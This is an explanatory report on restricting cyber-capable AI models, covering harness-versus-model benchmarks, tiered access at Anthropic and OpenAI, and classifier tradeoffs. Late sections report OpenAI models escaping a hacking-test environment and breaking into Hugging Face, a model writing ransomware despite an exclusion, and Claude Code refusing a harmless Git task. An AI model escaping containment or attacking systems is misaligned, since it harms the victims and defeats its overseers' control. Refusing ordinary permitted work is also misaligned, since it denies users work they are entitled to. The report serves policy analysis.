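Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models overrides earlier zero-retention agreements, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Eligible customers can still use older models and Opus 5 without retention. The storage system that Anthropic announced in September, which keeps data in the customer's own cloud, is supposed to offer the same privacy as zero retention while still catching misuse. How well it works against a dishonest reseller will depend on whether Anthropic can examine the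 records against the reseller's wishes. Constellation Research notes that OpenAI and other competitors continued to offer zero data retention after Anthropic restricted it, so a customer who wants to leave no record could use the same harness with one of their models.

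## Can a better harness around another model replace a restricted one?

A provider can review requests and close accounts only while people use its own model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within days, outsiders claimed they could get many of the same results from models anyone can use. If they were right, the restriction gave less protection than it seemed to.

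The answer may differ for three kinds of work. Finding a flaw means noticing a programming mistake that an attacker could use. Building an exploit means writing code that uses a known flaw to take control of the program. Running a whole attack means breaking into a network and moving through it to reach a goal.

### A simple harness with a stronger model

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Examples include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, which the model wrote a working exploit for by itself.

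The harness behind these results was simple. The model first ranked the target program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Many copies then worked in parallel on different files, starting with the most promising. Each copy ran in Claude Code, inside an isolated container with the program and its source code, and received a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

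Anthropic had used the same harness in earlier searches, so its design can't explain why Mythos Preview did better than older Claude models. The widest gap was in building exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

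That comparison depends heavily on two easily exploited flaws, which Mythos Preview used more than any others. *Section 3*, part of an online guide to Anthropic's system card for the model, reports that the model's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4% without them. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, a major defence in the real product, according to *Firefox 147*, another page of the guide. But even without the two flaws, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. The model's lead was therefore real, though 181 against 2 exaggerates its lead in full exploits.

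A broader test by Carlini and colleagues had a similar result. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, which is full control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

By contrast, Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws. On CyberGym, where a model receives a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A later correction raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%. Since a model already on general sale came this close, it was reasonable to ask how well cheaper models could do.

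### Eight small models and one function

AISLE, a security company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws, tried to answer that question within two days of Anthropic's announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, the company's founder and chief scientist, describes the test. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the faulty function from FreeBSD, along with some background on how it is used, and asked each model to assess the function's security in a single API call, without tools.

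All eight found the flaw. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

Recognizing the OpenBSD flaw takes several steps of mathematical reasoning, and AISLE's grades for the models' answers ranged from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model with 5.1 billion active parameters, produced a full explanation of the flaw and essentially the right fix. Kimi K2 got an A− for a partial explanation. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but classified the OpenBSD code as robust, so success on one flaw did not reliably predict success on another.

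A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and had AISLE run it on more models. The table shows the six models that completed three runs on both versions.

| Model | Correct on the flawed code | Correct on the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
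| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Twelve of the 18 answers about the repaired code were false alarms. This makes the original score of eight out of eight on the FreeBSD function much less impressive, since a program that called everything vulnerable would have scored the same. Unlike such a program, the models named the right flaw and explained it, but somebody searching for unknown flaws wouldn't know which explanations to believe.

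GPT-OSS-120b looks like an exception, with correct answers on both versions and the best grade on OpenBSD. But in another of AISLE's tests, it called a short, harmless piece of Java code critically vulnerable, while several smaller models got it right. It is hard to pick the best model for each flaw before seeing the results.

### Is isolating the code cheating?

The main objection to AISLE's test is that it removed the hardest part of the job, which is finding the relevant code. Mythos Preview started with an entire operating system, while the small models received only the relevant function. Some of AISLE's prompts also hinted at the type of mistake to consider. Fort accepts that the scores are an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

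He replies that isolating the code is the harness's job. A well-designed harness gives the model a large program one piece at a time, as Anthropic's did when it assigned a file to each copy of Mythos Preview.

This is a good reply as far as coverage goes. A harness doesn't need to be given the flaw's location if having the model read all the code is cheap enough. At $0.11 per million tokens, a model could read 100 million tokens of code for $11. Several passes with different questions would still cost very little.

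The reply is weaker on false alarms. Suppose a harness gives a model 10,000 functions, ten of which have a serious flaw, and the model catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The user has about 510 reports, and only 2% of them are real. If the model were wrong about two thirds of the harmless functions, as AISLE's six models were with the repaired FreeBSD code, there would be more than 6,600 false reports. The true rate is probably lower, since most functions look less suspicious than one that has just been repaired, but AISLE's test doesn't show how much lower.

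A harness can remove many false alarms by checking each report automatically. For memory errors, it can run the program with AddressSanitizer, the error detector used in the nine-bug experiment by Riegler and colleagues, and discard any report whose input doesn't cause a real fault. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bug reports Opus 4.6 sent to Firefox were genuine. But the model must first write an input that triggers the flaw, and the very small model in the nine-bug experiment often failed to do so.

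A provider can't restrict the ability to find flaws just by restricting the best model. Full searches are better evidence for this than AISLE's test, because in a full search nobody tells the model where to look. Open-weight models found real flaws this way in the Conduit experiment and in AgentFlow's browser search.

### AISLE's record on real software

AISLE has also found flaws that software maintainers have confirmed. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts more than 200 CVEs, including 20 of the 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities that the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026.

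He also compares AISLE with Anthropic. In the April release of OpenSSL, the maintainers credited AISLE with finding five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with finding one. AISLE shared the credit for that one and had reported it 63 days before the release. In FreeBSD, each company received credit for three, and AISLE found its three after the flaw Anthropic had showcased was fixed.

The maintainers decide who gets credit, so AISLE can't have invented these findings. But credits are a poor measure of which system is better, because they depend on how much code each company searched, how much it spent, and which projects it chose. They also undercount Anthropic's findings, since Anthropic said in April that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Fort acknowledges that both companies may have unpublished findings.

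The record also doesn't show that small models made the discoveries. AISLE says it has used many models, including Anthropic's, and that some current ones are fine-tuned versions of open-weight models. Fort doesn't match the credits to particular models or report what those models find without AISLE's harness. He concludes that the advantage lies in the system rather than the model, which is also AISLE's sales pitch. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells the models.

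The strongest independent evidence for Fort's view comes from curl, a widely used data transfer program that many AI tools had already searched for vulnerabilities. A scan with Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. Curl's creator wrote that he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools, which included AISLE. But curl is only one project, and it may have had few flaws left to find after so many searches.

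Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a big increase in spending, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the programme. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

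Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This is partly because a model that can build an exploit can use it to prove that a flaw is real. A strong model can save its user a lot of checking even if a cheaper one notices the same flaws. This saving matters more to defenders than to attackers, who need less validation.

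Fort does not claim that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at building exploits or at general reasoning. He argues that defenders rarely need exploits, because they can fix a flaw without knowing how somebody would attack it. This is a reasonable argument for a company that sells defence. But attackers do need exploits, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of what attackers could do with it.

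### Building exploits takes a stronger model

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides the best comparison of how well models build exploits. It tests them on 41 known, already repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Each model received a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, then had up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Automatic checks recorded how far it got on a ladder of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. Each model tried each flaw three times, and the best results counted.

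Lee and Brumley tested nine models in the same plain harness, and also tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each combination of model and harness exploited partly, gaining some control inside V8's security sandbox, and how many it exploited fully.

| Model | Harness | At least partial control | Full exploit | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Plain | 35 | 18 | $204 |
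| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain | 12 | 0 | $30 |
| GLM-5.1 | Plain | 3 | 0 | $6 |

Codex gave GPT-5.5 partial control over seven more flaws and cut the cost by about four fifths. But for full exploits, the model mattered far more than the harness. Codex added only one, while replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview in the plain harness added 18.

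Anthropic ran the Claude models itself but gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly later tally in which another model had fully exploited two of the 41 flaws, again only with a proprietary harness. Mythos Preview's total was 21, counting runs in which the harness prompted it to keep working or to wrap up.

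These results are for harnesses from May 2026, and someone could build a better one. In November, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a harness designed for much longer runs. The test ran two open-weight models on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. The score is the share of the 16 capabilities that a model reached, averaged over three runs.

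| Model | Original harness | Long-run harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.3% | 51.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 32.4% | 67.0% |

The new harness doubled both models' scores. With it, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored above the 58.6% that GPT-5.5 had reached in Lee and Brumley's tests, but below Mythos Preview's 91.1%. Neither open-weight model produced a full exploit in the original harness, but in the new one MiMo-V2.6-Pro produced full exploits for five of the 21 flaws and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for two.

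The comparison across models is uneven. The open-weight models had up to 2,000 turns per run, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had 300. GPT-5.5 might also have gained from the new harness. But Kang and colleagues chose flaws that Mythos Preview had already exploited, which favours that model.

An attacker would probably care more about money than turns, and the open-weight models had the smaller budget in dollars. A long run with MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $14.56 on average. Mythos Preview's runs in the comparable version of Lee and Brumley's test averaged about $299 across all 41 flaws, roughly 20 times as much. An attacker could therefore afford many more attempts with an open-weight model. Those attempts might not close the gap, because Kang and colleagues found that progress slowed as runs got longer. The gains from continuing were also smaller on the 20 flaws that Mythos Preview had not fully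 exploited.

A better harness can replace part of what a restricted model offers for building exploits. By November 2026, it could bring an open-weight model past the level GPT-5.5 had shown in the spring, at least on one benchmark of known flaws, though the model could not yet match Mythos Preview. The flaws also had published fixes, so exploiting them works only against people who have not updated their software.

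### Switching to another provider's model

Somebody who can't get Mythos Preview may not need an open-weight model, because another provider may sell something nearly as good. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on short security tasks that require expert knowledge. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a difference too small to rank them. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete AISI's simulation of a multi-stage attack on a company. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already on general sale.

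These results are hard to reconcile with the gap that Lee and Brumley found, of 18 full exploits to none. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that some of the early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received in April. The second is that many of the tests were too easy to separate the two models, because both scored close to the maximum.

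Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview did clearly better than GPT-5.5 on the harder tests that appeared in May.

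GPT-5.5 could therefore replace Mythos Preview for much security work, though not for the hardest exploits. A customer who switches to GPT-5.5 leaves Anthropic's control but is still subject to OpenAI's safeguards. An attacker will look for the least strict provider with a strong enough model, so Anthropic's restriction is less effective if its competitors' safeguards are lax.

### Open-weight models and whole attacks

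Users can run an open-weight model without going through a provider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The size of the gap depends on the length of the task. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest closed models even when it was new.

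AISI treats the results on whole attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked security skills or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because a better harness can help with planning and record-keeping. AISI did not try to tune its harness for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

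Price is less of an obstacle. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2 in July. It judged the model's overall abilities, not only its security abilities, to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

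If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026. But AISI warned against assuming this, because it had measured the lag against closed models that predated the jump in ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The November results from Kang and colleagues support the warning. Seven months after Anthropic's announcement, the two open-weight models they tested were still well behind at building exploits, even with a harness designed to help them. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months, so that forecast could still prove right.

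Mythos Preview also leads on whole attacks in a second AISI simulation, Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, the April version completed it in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. However, AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

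No published test shows an open-weight model in a better harness matching Mythos Preview on a whole attack. But many criminals don't need that much capability. The attackers that Anthropic caught in 2025 and 2026 carried out their attacks with older Claude models and some human direction. For attacks like these, an open-weight model as good as Opus 4.5 may already be enough.

### Did the harness builders succeed?

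Bruce Schneier wrote in a June 2026 essay, published on Schneier on Security, that open-source programmers who tried to build harnesses giving other models abilities like those of Mythos "largely succeeded", and he gave two examples.

One of Schneier's examples is a company in Prague that, he says, used a much smaller model and a more sophisticated harness to replicate the few abilities Anthropic had verifiably shown. This appears to be AISLE. But AISLE tested small models with single API calls and no tools, so the test doesn't show what a sophisticated harness adds. AISLE does use a sophisticated harness to search real software, but that is the company's own system, not the work of open-source programmers. The other example is a group that reportedly matched Fable, the version of Mythos with more safeguards, by combining several cheaper models. Schneier doesn't name the group or say which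 tasks it used, so the claim is weak evidence.

Other evidence better supports his claim about finding flaws. Outsiders have found serious flaws in real software without Mythos Preview, and some used open-weight models that no provider can switch off. "Largely succeeded" is a fair description of that work, though users of cheaper models have more false alarms to sort out.

Schneier's claim did not fairly describe exploit building in June, when the best result on the V8 flaws without Mythos Preview was two full exploits, both in a proprietary harness. In November, Kang and colleagues got five from MiMo-V2.6-Pro. That brings the evidence closer to his claim, but the five exploits still cover less than a quarter of the flaws in that test. The claim remains unproven for whole attacks.

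Schneier also argues that Fable's main advantage was how little harness it needed, more than its raw problem-solving ability. Experienced developers could already get creative and persistent work from other models, but Fable made this easy for everyone.

The evidence for Mythos Preview fits the second half of this argument. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. In Lee and Brumley's test, extra prompting from the harness did not increase the number of flaws the model fully exploited (18 without it, 16 with it). But a good harness has not brought other models close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, as it should have if needing less harness were the main difference.

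When a provider restricts such a model, skilled teams can therefore make up for some of what they lose by building a better harness, as AISLE's record suggests, while people without those skills lose much more. This makes a restriction more useful against large numbers of inexperienced attackers than against a well-funded intelligence service. The protection against inexperienced attackers also weakens whenever a skilled team publishes its harness.

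## Can a provider block dangerous uses without turning away defenders?

Restrictions on a model also affect the people who protect software, because a thief and a hired tester can send the same request. Even a question about what a program does could come from a company that found it on one of its servers, or from the criminal who wrote it and wants to learn how easily an investigator would recognise it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason.

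A provider could refuse everything that resembles hacking, but it would lose customers, because ordinary software work often overlaps with security. It relies on selling a model widely to recover the cost of training it. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a post by a security practitioner, reports that in April 2026 Claude Code refused to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, and suggested an older Claude model. Customers who keep meeting such refusals can also switch to another company, and in July CNA reported fears that American safeguards could drive customers to cheaper Chinese models.

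### What a good classifier gets wrong

A hypothetical provider receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 (0.1%) are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The provider therefore blocks 95 malicious requests and misses five, but it also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate requests. Only 95 of the 2,093 flags, or about 4.5%, are correct.

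Most of the flags in this example are wrong because attackers are so rare. If 10% of the requests were malicious, about 84% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Making the classifier more lenient would block fewer defenders but miss more attackers.

Verifying customers can improve the tradeoff between blocking dangerous uses and serving defenders. Suppose the provider checks customers' identities and purposes, turns the classifier off for those who pass, and keeps screening everyone else. In this example, approved customers send 60% of the legitimate requests. Some malicious requests also come from approved accounts, because a few applicants lie and thieves take over honest customers' accounts.

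| | Malicious requests that get through | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity check | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Careful check: 5% of malicious requests come from approved accounts | about 10 | 799 | 10% |
| Careless check: 30% of malicious requests come from approved accounts | about 34 | 799 | 8% |

With the careful check, the provider blocks 1,199 fewer legitimate requests than with no check and lets through about five more malicious ones. The careless check helps defenders no more than the careful one, but it lets through nearly seven times as many malicious requests as having no check.

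One attack on a hospital may do more harm than a thousand delayed bug fixes, so a provider can't weigh blocking attackers against serving defenders just by counting requests. But it can limit the damage from approving the wrong customer. It can still block the most dangerous requests from approved customers, and keep records so that it can investigate those customers later. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of this approach, called tiered access, in which customers who pass checks get the same or similar models with fewer restrictions.

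### Anthropic's route from 50 partners to three tiers

Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected participants to search their own systems for flaws and carry out penetration tests. They could reach the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud platforms, so they could run it in their own harnesses. Anthropic was therefore relying on its choice of customers rather than on control of their tools.

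In June, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

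That month Anthropic also began offering one model in two forms. Fable 5, which is on general sale, falls back to a weaker model for offensive security work, while Mythos 5 has fewer blocks and is only for vetted customers. George Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also differ only in their safeguards. Someone who gets past Fable's classifiers therefore reaches abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers, which gives Anthropic a reason to set those classifiers strictly. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate security work might be diverted too, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

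Anthropic can also sell the results of a restricted model's work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, now uses Mythos 5. Customers get the findings but can't put the model in another harness. Here a first-party harness does limit misuse, because a customer can't easily turn a code scanner into a tool for moving through somebody else's network. But a code scanner is also of little use to an investigator who needs to analyse an attack in progress.

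On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. The table summarises the three new tiers, as described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Who can qualify | Permitted work | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their organisation's systems, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, and finding and confirming vulnerabilities | A few days |
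| Red Team Access | Corporate and government teams that simulate attacks, and security testing firms, but not individuals | The above, plus authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | A limited group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, telecom networks and flight operating systems | The widest range of security work, with the fewest blocks | Case by case, together with the US government |

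Even for customers with Red Team Access, Anthropic blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. Customers may test only systems they have permission to assess, but Anthropic usually can't confirm that permission from their requests. Anthropic also requires these customers to let it store their data, though it temporarily exempts organisations it has already approved to use its strongest models without storage.

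Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| General sale | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

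The success rate with Red Team Access, 68%, is about the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards. Safeguards would therefore barely hinder an impostor who obtained Red Team Access on tasks of this kind, which makes the longer review sensible. Defense Access is much safer to grant by mistake. However, the benchmark measures only work that Anthropic wants to block at that level, so it doesn't show how often Defense Access still interrupts malware analysis, which defenders also need to know.

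Customers outside the programme can still use Claude to review code, fix known problems, sort security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in code they own.

### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI admitted far more people from an early stage. In April 2026, it said it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through their OpenAI representative (SecureWorld, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, 2026). Participants could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. In May, OpenAI released a limited preview of a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

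In August, OpenAI set up two tiers under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, including those who analyse malware, respond to incidents or check that a fix works. Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the separate safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives people whose authorised work includes developing exploits or testing defences access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training for security work.

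OpenAI measured how often each model answered a set of advanced requests, such as those for chaining several flaws into an attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general sale | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the separate safeguards raised the rate by only half a percentage point because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. To serve customers who do this kind of work, OpenAI had to train the model differently. The test leaves out most of the everyday work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so the result doesn't mean Blue is useless.

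Daybreak Red customers benefit more from fewer refusals than from greater model skill. On ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard 300 turns, although GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on another exploit benchmark. If OpenAI approved the wrong applicant for Red, the main harm would come from requests that the model no longer refused.

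Daybreak accepts individuals and organisations for both tiers. OpenAI verifies their identity, makes them attest that their work is authorised, and monitors their use. From September it also required individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. This doesn't protect against stolen API keys, which a thief can use without signing in.

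Some of OpenAI's precautions work only in its own harness. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before they run. Customers with an outside harness have to build an equivalent themselves, and OpenAI doesn't require them to use Codex.

OpenAI had argued for wide access, but it took a similarly restrictive approach with GPT-6 Astra, which was more dangerous than its earlier models. In August it delayed Astra after finding critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It released the model in September, but the version on general sale refuses advanced security requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the full security capabilities to a small group of testers.

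### When the wrong people get access

Vetting an organisation doesn't vet everyone who can use its account. A small group in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group relied partly on a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and partly on information from an earlier leak. The Next Web reports that members showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, and that they had been using the model for two weeks when the story appeared on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

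The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. But the case shows that Anthropic could fail to stop unauthorised use of its most restricted model for two weeks, even with only about 50 organisations admitted. David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have obtained the model, but his only evidence was the ease of the first leak.

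A provider can also approve somebody too quickly or fail to enforce the limits of an approval. The practitioner whose Git request Claude Code refused applied to Anthropic's verification programme and got approval within a few days. The approval excluded writing ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway. In the post, the practitioner calls the verification "[not] exactly robust" and compares it with the identity checks that banks must make. Banks must also learn each customer's normal activity and watch risky customers more closely. This is one person's experience with the programme in its first weeks, and Anthropic has since reorganised it. Still, it fits the invented example, in which a careless check cancels much of the benefit of a good classifier.

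### The investigators who had to use another model

The false alarm with the greatest consequences so far came in July 2026, after an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

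The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. To analyse the log, it had to submit the attacker's real commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. Using analysis agents built on that model, the team finished in hours what would usually take days.

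In this case, defenders replaced a restricted model with one they could run themselves. The restricted models were stronger, but the investigators only needed one that was good enough to read the log and would not refuse. Running it themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Better vetting would have solved only the problem of refusals, because even a vetted customer of OpenAI or Anthropic still has to send such material to somebody else's servers.

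When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know which model the attacker had used. It pointed out that the attacker hadn't been bound by any usage policy, while safeguards had blocked its investigators. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage".

The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) explains that they escaped an environment where it was testing their hacking skills with fewer refusals and without the classifiers it uses for customers. The breach is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender in an emergency, but not that outside attackers already have equally capable models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

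OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Earlier membership might have let the team use OpenAI's models for the investigation, but an organisation that applies after an intrusion may wait days for approval. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026), Ondrejka proposes emergency approval during major incidents, with a record of every action. He also suggests measuring how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool. Ondrejka acknowledges that his company, which makes planning software for the military, has a commercial interest in the access rules, but both proposals address what went wrong at Hugging Face. A fast approval process would be an obvious target for impostors, so it would work best for organisations whose identity the provider had already checked.

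### How wide should access be?

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that providers should make their strongest security capabilities widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI, he argues, so defenders have more to gain from it.

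Saxe also argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on models that their providers monitor, especially since open-weight models are only months behind. The record so far gives this little support, since attackers such as GTG-1002 did rely on Claude, and monitoring caught that group too late for some of its victims. If wide access meant no blocking, the provider in the invented example would stop obstructing 1,998 legitimate requests but let 95 more malicious ones through. It would then have to find the attackers behind them before they did much damage.

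Anthropic justified its narrow release in April as a way to gain time. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, including some who might not release them safely, and it never claimed that it could keep such capabilities from spreading. In the meantime, maintainers of important software could fix flaws in their code, and Anthropic could test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

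That interval lasted only about two months, from when Mythos Preview was announced to when Fable 5 went on general sale, although Fable 5 had classifiers that its predecessor's partners did not face. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that organisations have long taken weeks or months to install available fixes, so many would still be exposed after two months. Schools, hospitals and utilities often can't afford good defences or run old systems that no longer receive fixes.

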